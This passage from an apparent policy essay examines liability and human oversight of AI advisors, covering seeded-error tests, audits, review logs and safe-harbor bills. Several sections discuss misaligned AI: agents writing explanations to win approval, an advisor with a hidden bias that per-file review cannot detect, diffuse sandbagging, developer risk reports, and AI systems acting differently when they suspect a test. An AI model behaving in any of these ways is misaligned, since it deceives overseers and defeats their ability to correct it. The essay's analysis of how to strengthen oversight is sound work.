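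The previous section suggested that a board could show its independence by documenting where it disagreed with an AI system. That works only while disagreement is hard to fake. An AI system can now raise four thoughtful objections to its own recommendation and answer each one, and the file will look like the record of a debate. Software has a more mixed effect on minutes. Keeping a full transcript of a meeting makes it harder to pretend that a two-minute discussion was a long one, but using software to turn the transcript into polished minutes makes it easier, particularly if the company then deletes the transcript.

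*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026), a paper on supervising AI agents, describes the danger as text that has the form of an explanation but is written to win approval rather than to be true. An agent that succeeds whenever someone approves its work will learn what its supervisor accepts, which may differ from what the task requires. Lumbroso expects this gap to grow when agents supervise other agents with one person at the top, because the agents in each layer aim for what they guess the layer above will approve.

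Lumbroso cites research in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while a source they could check helped them tell the two apart. The study of 46 physicians gives reason to doubt that sources reliably help. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77 percent of the time, up from 34 percent. But physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35 percent of the time, down from 92 percent. The comparison depends partly on which citations physicians judged to be supportive, so some of the difference may come from the advice itself. Still, a source offers little protection if its presence persuades people that they don't need to check it, and a memo full of references will probably reassure a judge in the same way.

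A pure outcome standard avoids this problem, because no memo changes whether the man qualified for his payments. Under ordinary negligence, however, the court will be reading the same memos when it decides whether the officer took reasonable care.

### Overriding the AI becomes the act that needs a defense

Suppose each file needs a yes or a no, the advisor is right on 99.5 percent of files, the officer alone would be right on 95 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the advisor is right about 91 percent of the time. An officer who backs her own judgment in those cases will therefore usually be wrong, and she will be penalized for it under an outcome standard. A process standard won't help her much either, because a reasonable officer who knew the odds would have deferred. To justify overriding the advisor, she needs to show that she had information it lacked, such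 as something she learned from a phone call to the bank.

Negligence depends on what reasonably careful colleagues do, so the standard can shift as their habits change. Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau predicted in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that malpractice law would eventually require doctors to use machine diagnosis once it became clearly better. They worried that doctors would come to rely on it too much. Helleringer and Möslein make much the same prediction for company directors.

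*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 American adults, acting as mock jurors, each read one of four versions of a case. An AI system recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. A physician advised to give standard care faced less risk of liability if he accepted the advice than if he rejected it. But a physician advised to give unusual treatment got no similar protection from rejecting the advice and giving standard care. Legal scholars had expected jurors to punish physicians for following an AI system away from standard care, and these results suggest that the risk is smaller than they feared.

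In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain-bleed case, 56 percent sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and 73 percent did when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. When the AI had missed it too, 50 percent sided with the patient, which was not clearly different from the result without AI. Disagreeing with the AI therefore hurt the radiologist much more than agreeing with it helped. Telling people about the AI's error rates tended to help the radiologist.

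Participants in both studies read a short case alone, without hearing expert witnesses or discussing it with other jurors. Holding the AI's warning against the radiologist is also not simply a bias, since the warning shows that someone could have found the bleed. But in these studies, the AI was right every time it disagreed with him. In real clinics, a radiologist may correctly dismiss dozens of false alarms, and none of those patients will sue. If he learns from the one case that reaches a jury, he will order more scans whenever the AI flags something, even when he is confident that nothing is there.

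Whether overseers follow the AI's advice also depends on whether it recommends caution or leniency. A doctor can easily accept a recommendation for an extra scan, because the patient and the insurer bear the cost. Kentucky's judges, who risked blame themselves, mostly resisted advice to be lenient. The reversal is therefore likely to come first where the AI recommends caution.

### When results come too late or teach too little

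An outcome standard relies on people finding out the results, on someone being able to bear the consequences, and on the overseer or her successors learning from what happened. Any of these conditions can fail, and more capable AI advisors make some failures more likely because people will trust them with bigger decisions.

Irreversible harm is the simplest case. A court can make a hospital pay for an unnecessary amputation, but the threat of payment protects the patient only if it prevents the operation. Sometimes nobody can establish that the advice was wrong. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) discusses choices that rule out their alternatives. For example, a student might choose computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while the same technology reshapes the entry-level jobs it leads to. She never finds out how her life would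 have gone if she had chosen differently. A process standard can still apply to whoever advised her, because it doesn't require that comparison.

Damage can also exceed the total wealth of the responsible party. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a plant on an AI system's advice, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that does $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 million a year, but the company can lose at most its own value, so its expected liability is $100,000 a year. It has no financial reason to spend $1 million a year on a check that would prevent the accident. A regulator that inspects checks before any accident can require them anyway, which is the best argument for process standards where the stakes are this high. The inspector then has to tell checks that work from checks done for show, without having seen the accident they are meant to prevent.

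In the third case, one model's error reaches thousands of overseers. Suppose 2,000 officers use the same advisor, and it mistakes one insurer's payouts for wages. If each officer sees two such files a year, 4,000 people lose their payments, but no officer sees a pattern. Under an outcome standard, each officer answers for two mistakes that any colleague would also have made. Under a process standard, all 2,000 may have done everything their manual required. Lumbroso gives a related example from Virginia, where judges departed from a risk score in racially uneven ways. The rules did not require judges to record auditable reasons, and the pattern appeared only when researchers analyzed the sentences together.

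Shared errors also defeat the usual safeguards. A second officer who consults the same model doesn't provide an independent check, and neither does a second AI system if it was trained on similar data and makes the same mistake. Insurers can normally cover many small errors because the claims don't all arrive at once, but a fault in one widely used model produces all its claims together.

### An advisor whose aims differ from its user's

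The advisor might not be trying to give the right answer, though we have assumed so far that it is. A vendor could tune it to favor the vendor's own products, or its training could have given it goals that nobody intended, which researchers call misalignment. In either case, its recommendations might not look wrong.

Suppose an agency's AI advisor recommends contractors, and in 1,000 decisions the same two firms are equally good choices. A neutral advisor would pick each firm about 500 times, while one with a hidden bias toward the first firm might pick it 600 times. Every recommendation is defensible, so an overseer who reads each file carefully will find nothing wrong, and the results will look fine too because both firms do decent work. An officer who handles 20 of the decisions will see the first firm win about 12 times, which could easily happen by chance. Across all 1,000 decisions,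 a neutral advisor would almost never pick the first firm 600 times. An overseer can therefore detect the bias only by counting picks across many decisions, and she has to suspect it before she knows what to count.

Whoever adopts the advisor therefore needs evidence about the system as a whole, because judging each file by process or by outcome does not address the problem. Most of that evidence belongs to the company that built the system.

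Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an attempt to provide such evidence. To assess the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, it makes eight main claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Among other dangers, it considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks, much like the advisor that favors one contractor. Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed the assessment, and the report includes its review. Models with and without hidden aims might both write a reasonable review, so readers can use it to find weak arguments but not to determine whether Claude is trustworthy.

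METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

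This is the "careless but right" row of the table at the start, applied to a developer. Under an outcome standard, nobody has grounds to complain, because no catastrophe has happened. METR applied a process standard and found the reasoning inadequate. The difference matters because the argument depends partly on the models' limited ability. That part will stop being true as models improve, and the company would then have to rely on the parts METR found weak.

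METR had made a similar criticism in the spring, when it reviewed an earlier report on the danger of AI automating research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had come in since, and would probably have rejected it based on the report alone. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have passed both reports.

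The October review also shows how much an outsider depends on the company. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review, although it did neither. METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

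Ajeya Cotra, who works on such investigations at METR, thinks trust is the wrong basis. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that developers' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify, and that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Scientists could then judge the investigators too, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Fairness opinions raised the same problem when the banks writing them had a stake in the deal. Her proposal conflicts with developers' wish to keep their methods secret, and the November redactions suggest that they usually succeed.

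### The case for less human review

If the AI is reliably better than the person checking it, perhaps the person should stop checking. The arithmetic above supports this. When an advisor has a 0.5 percent error rate, an officer who catches one error in ten and wrongly overturns one correct recommendation in a hundred almost triples the error rate. More people lose payments they are owed, and the agency spends $50 a file that it could have used to answer appeals. *RareLens* suggests that some patients would be better off if physicians accepted the system's answer more often.

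On this view, responsibility should move to those who choose, test and monitor the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* separates real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people watch performance across many cases and can retrain or redesign the system. It also warns against making people responsible for harm they cannot prevent. The officer with 60 files to finish by Friday is in that position. The manager who bought the advisor could have tested it on old cases with known answers and could switch it off.

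Outcomes are also a much fairer test of the manager than of the officer. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, an officer who decides 200 files a year will have one error on average, and chance determines whether she has none or three. An agency that decides 200,000 will have about 1,000 errors, and if its error rate doubles, chance is not a plausible explanation. So as advisors improve, an outcome standard becomes nearly useless for judging individual overseers but still works for large organizations, provided that someone finds the errors and no single error is catastrophic.

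The roles can also be reversed, with the AI checking the human. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, clinicians made the decisions and an AI system reviewed them. Treatment errors, as rated by physicians, fell by 12.7 percent. The AI can draw on a wide range of guidelines and doesn't lose focus after many patients, so it is better suited than a clinician to watching for rare mistakes. The clinician stays in charge, but may come to assume that a decision is right whenever the AI doesn't flag a problem.

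The argument for less review has a serious weakness: it assumes the advisor is reliably better than people. An advisor that outperforms people on last year's cases may fail when a bank changes its labels or a new insurer enters the market. An advisor with aims of its own could also do well on every test and still favor its contractor. And the agency can compare the advisor with people only while it has people who can decide a file without it. Officers who spend five years approving recommendations may lose the skill they would need to detect a decline in the advisor's performance.

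None of this means every officer should read every file. An agency would learn more from a few officers who decide a sample of files without seeing the AI's advice, with enough time to do it properly, than from hundreds who approve each recommendation in ten seconds. Claimants may also know relevant facts even when the AI knows more about benefits law, as the man with the insurance payout knew what the payment was for. Claimants therefore need someone with the power to correct a decision when they point out what is wrong with it, however rarely the AI errs.

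## How could a safe harbor reward scrutiny instead of paperwork?

The effect of a safe harbor depends on which steps it rewards. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance with rules such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. An auditor can go through a checklist, or researchers can test whether overseers catch errors.

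Their sample checklist items cover whether the overseer has been made aware of her tendency to trust AI too much, whether she has had adequate training in what the system can and can't do, and whether there is a stop button. A benefits agency could tick all three after an hour-long presentation, even if its officers kept approving files without reading them.

In a test, overseers would work with the system for a set period while researchers recorded how many wrong outputs the overseers noticed and corrected. For example, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared reviewers who had an AI system's recommendations with reviewers who did not. The reviewers had to check that each case met the legal requirements for a default judgment, which a court gives against someone who never answered a lawsuit. Reviewers with the AI followed some wrong recommendations but caught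 most of them, and they gained more from its good advice than they lost from its mistakes.

Langer and colleagues warn that such tests are expensive and require people trained in psychology or a related field. One study is rarely enough, and results from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat a test after the system or the staff changes. Relying on results from other studies is risky too, because most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

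Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding a test if the result is unclear. But an agency with a hollow program will usually pass the checklist clearly, so the test would seldom be used where it was most needed. Agencies could instead make testing easy enough to be routine by building it into daily work.

### Seeded errors

A *seeded error* is a known wrong recommendation placed in the workflow to test whether overseers catch it. Suppose an agency handles 5,000 recommendations a month, and 100 of them are wrong recommendations about invented claimants, so nobody loses real payments. If the officers catch 70, their estimated detection rate is 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of:

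0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) = 0.70 ± 0.09

The true rate is therefore probably between 61 and 79 percent. A team that signs everything will catch almost no errors, however well it fills in its forms. The agency couldn't learn this from the advisor's real errors, because at an error rate of 0.5 percent there would be only about 25 a month, and most of those that officers missed would never be discovered.

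If 20 officers share the work, each sees only five seeded errors a month. An officer who catches 70 percent in the long run will catch two or fewer in about one month in six, and all five about as often. After a year she will have seen 60, and the margin of error on her catch rate will still be about 12 points either way. That is enough to distinguish her from a colleague who catches 30 percent, but not from one who catches 60. Someone who reads nothing is much easier to spot. A 70 percent officer would miss all five about once in 400 months, so a single score of zero is a good reason to ask what happened.

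Airports have the most experience with this method. Software inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags and tells the screener immediately whether she found them. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analyzes 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compares the scores with the results of covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79 percent of the real items on average. Those who scored one standard deviation above average had nearly 50 percent higher odds of finding an item, which is a detection rate of roughly 85 percent. So a seeded test can measure performance on the real task, at least where the planted items resemble real ones.

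Buser and colleagues also calculated how many tests a fair individual score requires. They measured *reliability*, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in performance rather than chance. About 100 tests gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for a first impression or for comparing groups. If a score has consequences for the person, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 tests on average. At five tests a month, the benefits officer would need 20 months to reach 0.7 and three and a half years to reach 0.8. Officers may differ from one another more than trained screeners do, in which case fewer tests would be enough. Even so, an agency of this size should hesitate to discipline anyone over a slightly low score.

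A test that uses planted errors depends on how realistic those errors are. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 test images for *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, and about a third of the images showed visible flaws or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65 percent of images in which the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent of those in which the threat was placed in a bag.

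Planted errors can also be too easy to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on ten scientific papers containing 100 planted errors. The first set was so basic that the AI systems quickly found them. To make subtler errors, the researchers had to delete information as well as insert mistakes. An agency could likewise remove the line that names an insurer as the source of a deposit and see whether the officer asks where the money came from.

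Testers can keep their tests hidden if they take enough care. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, studied how evidence normally reached each of its departments and then submitted mock cases in the same way. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hund, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the laboratory's analysts completed 901 of these cases from 2015 to 2018 and recognized only 51 as tests.

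The mistakes of a capable AI advisor are harder to imitate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that AI systems make errors in patterns that people cannot reliably detect by reviewing outputs. Testers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. An agency can improve its tests by reusing real errors from appeals, but those are errors that somebody found. Testers also can't plant a hidden preference for one contractor in a single file. A detection rate from seeded errors is therefore best treated as an optimistic estimate. Unlike a checklist, it can still show that a team is not checking at all.

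### Making protection depend on a minimum rate

A legislature could give the agency a safe harbor from penalties for a missed error if its officers had caught at least 60 of that month's 100 seeded errors. A team that catches 70 percent of errors on average would pass in about 99 months out of 100, and a team that catches 50 percent would pass in about three. The man who lost his disability payments should still get them back, because the safe harbor would protect the agency from punishment but not from having to correct its mistakes.

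The rule also needs a limit on wrong rejections, since officers who reject everything will catch all 100 seeded errors. If there are 25 real errors a month and officers detect 70 percent of them, they catch about 17, so about 17 wrong rejections a month would cancel out the benefit of review. Officers reject few files, so the agency can have someone else decide each rejected file again and count the wrong rejections.

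An outsider should write the tests, because an agency that writes its own will be tempted to make them easy. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest test images when the average detection rate approaches 90 percent. At the airport they studied, scores rose over the four years until many screeners were near the top and their scores barely differed. The screeners may have become more skilled or just learned to recognize the test images.

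Courts have some experience using tested performance as evidence. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues that nobody can judge how much a forensic finding is worth without known error rates, and presents Houston's mock cases as a way to measure them. An officer's signature likewise means much more if her team catches 70 percent of planted errors than if it catches 5 percent.

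Reading every file may not be worthwhile even when officers catch most errors. Under the earlier model's costs, if the advisor is wrong 0.5 percent of the time and officers catch 70 percent of its errors, each reading costs $50 and prevents an average of $35 of harm. A minimum detection rate therefore makes sense only where errors are more common or do more damage.

Testing would be hardest for small organizations, which Langer and colleagues worry may avoid AI altogether if they can't tell what the law requires. A company whose only recruiter handles 250 recommendations a month could seed five errors a month at the same proportion, so it would need 20 months to collect 100 results. An industry body could write shared tests to reduce the cost, and the AI system's vendor could combine results from many customers. Combined results would show whether people can catch errors with that system,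 but not whether a particular company's recruiter reads the files. A small company might qualify for the safe harbor by using a system that had passed such tests, unless its own recruiter repeatedly missed every seeded error.

### When the rate becomes the target

*Airport security contradictions* (Bassetti, 2017), based on 13 months of observing security guards at an Italian airport, shows what can happen when an employer punishes low scores. In autumn 2013, the guards' employer began to impose unpaid extra hours or a pay cut on anyone who detected less than 80 percent of the test images in a month. At about the same time, another company updated the images to include everyday items such as nail files and small containers of liquid.

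Guards responded by pressing the test button for nearly every container that passed. This protected their scores but made the lines longer, and their manager accepted it. The guards also fought the penalties through meetings and a complaint to labor inspectors. The employer eventually replaced the penalties with extra training, but the guards kept pressing the button.

Guards had also learned to recognize individual test images. One guard correctly identified a picture that colleagues knew as "the three balls" but had no idea what the balls were, so she could pass the test without being able to recognize the threat.

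The new images and the penalties were introduced together, so their effects can't be separated from Bassetti's account alone. Guards said the everyday items distracted them from real dangers, and they might have pressed the button too often even without penalties. But the employer left an obvious loophole by punishing missed tests and not false alarms. The benefits agency could close that loophole by limiting wrong rejections, and regularly replacing the tests would make them harder to memorize.

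The agency could also reduce the pressure by tying legal protection to the team's rate and using individual results mainly for training. But if one officer in 20 reads nothing, the team's rate falls only from 70 to 66.5 percent, so the agency would still have to follow up on officers who score zero.

### A judgment recorded before the advice

A safe harbor could instead require a form of cognitive forcing, in which the officer records her own decision before she sees the AI's. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin gives the example of a sentencing system in which judges enter their reasoning before they see a risk score. If the two conflict, the system prompts the judge to reconcile them.

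*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, a systematic review, found two studies that compared when radiologists looking for lung nodules saw the AI's findings. Radiologists caught about 2 percentage points more of the nodules when they saw the findings after their own reading than when they saw them from the start, but they took longer. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide for hospitals, similarly describes reading with the AI from the start as faster and only minimally less accurate.

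The gain in accuracy may be too small to justify doing this for every file. The record is more valuable, because it shows what the officer could work out alone. An agency might hide the advice on a random 5 percent of files, or 250 a month, and have an auditor check the answers. The auditor would soon notice an officer who entered the same quick guess every time. But the officer would know which files came without advice and might read only those carefully, so the results would show how well she can judge a file better than they show how she usually works.

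### Audits that include approvals

Auditors should sample overrides and approvals separately. Managers naturally look at overrides, because it is unusual for an officer to disagree with the AI, but the errors an officer missed are among her approvals. If officers override 50 of 5,000 recommendations, an auditor who examines only overrides will never see the other 4,950, while a random sample of 100 files will include only about one override.

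Random audits give officers a reason to read the file only if the auditor can tell when a record was written without a real review. The best way for her to tell is to ask officers about details that don't appear in the AI's summary. She should also decide the file herself before she sees what anyone else concluded. Houston's laboratory introduced this practice for firearms evidence so that a second examiner doesn't know what the first one found (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2015).

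*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar audit for companies that use AI to do AI research. For randomly selected outputs, a company would record whether a person reviewed the work, how much AI helped with the review, what defects turned up, how serious they were and how long they took to find. Recording AI's help is particularly useful because an officer who asks one model to check another may believe she has reviewed the file.

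*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) also proposes that auditors check whether reviewers could change outcomes in practice. An auditor could trace what happened after each override. If a supervisor reversed most overrides, officers would learn to stop disagreeing, and their approvals would be weak evidence of what they thought.

Audits can miss rare errors. If officers miss 30 percent of the advisor's 25 real errors each month, seven or eight wrong approvals remain, and a sample of 100 files will usually contain none of them. To judge whether review is worth its cost, an agency therefore needs both seeded errors to measure its detection rate and audits over a longer period to estimate how often the advisor is wrong.

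### Logs of what the officer opened

Software can record which documents an officer opened and for how long. If she signs a statement that she reviewed the bank records but the log shows she never opened them, her statement is not good evidence of a real review. Similar timing data raised the doubts about Cigna's denials.

Short review times are harder to interpret when the reviewer did look at the case. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German program in which radiologists took a median of 16 seconds to read an exam the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds to read one it had not classified. When a safety feature drew their attention to a suspicious exam, they took 99 seconds. The shorter times for exams tagged as normal could reflect automation bias or a sensible use of time. The second explanation has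 some support, because the researchers calculated that the AI group's cancer detection rate would have been 16.7 percent higher than the comparison group's even if no radiologist had read those exams.

In another study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the average reading time from 21 seconds to 13. Radiologists raised fewer false alarms but also detected 7 percent fewer cancers. Faster reading accompanied good results in one study and mixed results in the other, so a court should not treat reading time as a measure of care.

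Logs are also easy to game. An officer can open a bank statement without reading it, or have an AI agent open every document for her, so a record that a statement was opened shows only that someone could have checked it. If the safe harbor required five minutes per file, many files would stay open for just over five minutes. A record that nobody opened a statement is still strong evidence that nobody checked it, so logs are better for denying protection than for granting it.

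Constant monitoring may also make the job worse. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases. A rule that rewarded officers for opening every document would push them toward the method these participants disliked most. An agency could limit the surveillance by consulting logs only in an audit or after a complaint, and by not using them to rank officers by speed.

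### Protecting the officer but not the organization

A law could protect an officer who followed a sound process but still make the agency pay for the harm. The agency would then have a financial reason to give officers enough time, run honest tests and replace an AI advisor whose mistakes officers can't catch. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports a seminar's view that good oversight depends on workload, training, time and system design, most of which an employer controls.

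Without such a rule, the overseer can become what Htin calls a "liability sponge." In 2018, a self-driving Uber car in Arizona failed to classify a pedestrian correctly and killed her. The safety driver had been watching a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver was careless, but Uber had given her a passive monitoring job in which people predictably lose attention.

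Htin would require the organization that uses an AI system to design jobs in which people can really oversee it, and the company that develops the system to show that it is robust. If the system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume that the developer had been negligent unless it could document that it had followed a recognized risk-management standard. This exception would again reward paperwork, since a company can compile such documents without testing a single overseer. Courts could fix this by giving the documents weight only if they included test results.

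Seeded errors could also help divide responsibility. Suppose officers catch 80 percent of mislabelled payouts when they have ten minutes per file and 20 percent when they have one. An agency that allows one minute is at fault for the difference. If officers catch almost none even with plenty of time, human review is not a safeguard against that error, so either the developer has to fix the error or the agency has to stop using the system for those files.

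Contracts can undo this division. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, says that leading developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to business customers who have limited ability to test the models. Its model bill would hold these developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims wouldn't have to prove that human control was absent, and a developer couldn't avoid liability by showing that a person had clicked "approve." Htin opposes strict liability as a general rule because making developers pay for every misuse of their models could stifle open-source development.

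Individual protection can also leave the officer with no personal reason to read the evidence, so the agency has to supply one through supervision and the ordinary consequences of doing a job badly. Her protection should therefore end if the log shows that she never opened the evidence or if she keeps missing every seeded error. An agency that pays for every error that surfaces may also become too reluctant to stop payments, just as an officer would, so audits need to count payments wrongly continued as well as payments wrongly stopped.

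### Bills that reward disclosure

Recent American bills offer protection mainly in exchange for publishing information. The RISE Act, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would protect AI developers from civil liability for certain errors. PYMNTS reports that it covers only products used by licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers. According to VentureBeat, a developer would have to publish the model's testing methods, performance and limitations, along with the instructions that shape its behavior. This could help a doctor decide when to doubt the advice. But a developer could publish accurate figures without knowing whether doctors catch the model's mistakes.

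According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), Illinois bill SB 3444 would limit a developer's liability for disasters such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. The limit would apply if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. A company could meet the second condition with a report that honestly describes weak safeguards.

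LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), comments from a legal think tank, calls safe harbors for AI companies risky while nobody knows how large the dangers are or how well the safeguards work. Ordinary liability can adapt as people learn more. A tested minimum rate answers only part of this objection. It measures whether one safeguard works, but a test written in 2026 may miss the errors of a 2028 model, and the safe harbor would keep protecting companies until someone updated it.

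A proposal from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, comes closer to testing people. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) want leading developers to report how many deliberately planted flaws get past both their automated monitors and their human reviewers. They also want flawed proposals planted for major decisions, such as whether to release a model, and a count of how many the responsible people reject. They note that American clinical laboratories must already test samples whose results the regulator knows and the laboratory doesn't, or face sanctions.

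Testers have measured what some of the companies' automated monitors miss, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers behind them. They also warn that such tests probably overstate how much would be caught in practice, because people and AI systems behave differently when they suspect a test. Their proposal would inform governments but would not protect anyone from liability, so companies would have less reason to manipulate the results than under a safe harbor. A bad score could still embarrass them, however.

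Insurance could reward tested performance without a fixed threshold. Htin expects insurers to act as regulators by charging less to companies that take worthwhile precautions. If the agency's advisor makes 25 real errors a month and each missed one costs $10,000, the insurer can expect $250,000 in claims from a team that catches none and $75,000 from a team that catches 70 percent. It could pass on part of the difference as a lower premium. A premium based on the measured rate would reward every improvement, whereas a safe harbor with a minimum of 60 percent gives the agency no reason to improve from 60 to 90. Victims would also be compensated. But the insurer has to pay for the testing or trust the agency's own figures, and it may settle for a checklist if its competitors do.
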